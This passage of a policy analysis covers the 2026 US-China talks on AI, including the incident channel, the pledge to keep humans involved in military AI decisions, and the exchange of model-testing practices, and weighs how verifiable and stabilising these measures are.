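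Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks in 2026. After Trump visited China in May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a formal dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

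US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his remarks, adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

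Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. According to Reuters (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work.

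"Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, which would rule out the fast option for many weapons. It could also mean that a general approves a campaign and autonomous weapons carry it out, which would allow the fast option. Neither side can easily check which meaning the other has adopted, so the understanding may do little to reassure a military that fears its rival is cheating.

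Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, made a similar point about the September agreements, which have no means of enforcement or verification. She sees them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and could lower the risk of accidental escalation. They would not slow AI development on either side or change the balance of power.

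The incident channel is the least risky of the announced measures, because it adds almost nothing to either side's weapons. It is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that borrows from the two militaries' existing talks on safety at sea. They argue that such contacts last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical.

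The exchange on testing comes closer to sharing assurance methods. Bessent described it as covering models before their release, so it may concern commercial systems more than weapons, though both countries' militaries can build on commercial models. At the same time, his government limits China's chip purchases, and he told CNBC that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This combination makes some sense under the models of AI races, because limits on chips make it harder for the recipient of safety help to turn the effort it saves into speed, and they reduce the pressure on the leader. But the limits may also convince Chinese leaders that they are losing, which is when a laggard gambles.

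None of these announcements includes a transfer of monitors, locks or testing tools for weapons. If the two governments want to start with something military, AI that analyses early-warning data would be a sensible choice. A false alarm could harm both countries, and neither gains much from its rival having a worse warning system. They could compare how many trials the software should pass and how an operator should question its output, without exchanging sensor data. But one government might trust better-tested software enough to give people less time to check a warning, so the two would do well to agree on a minimum time for human review before they share the tests.
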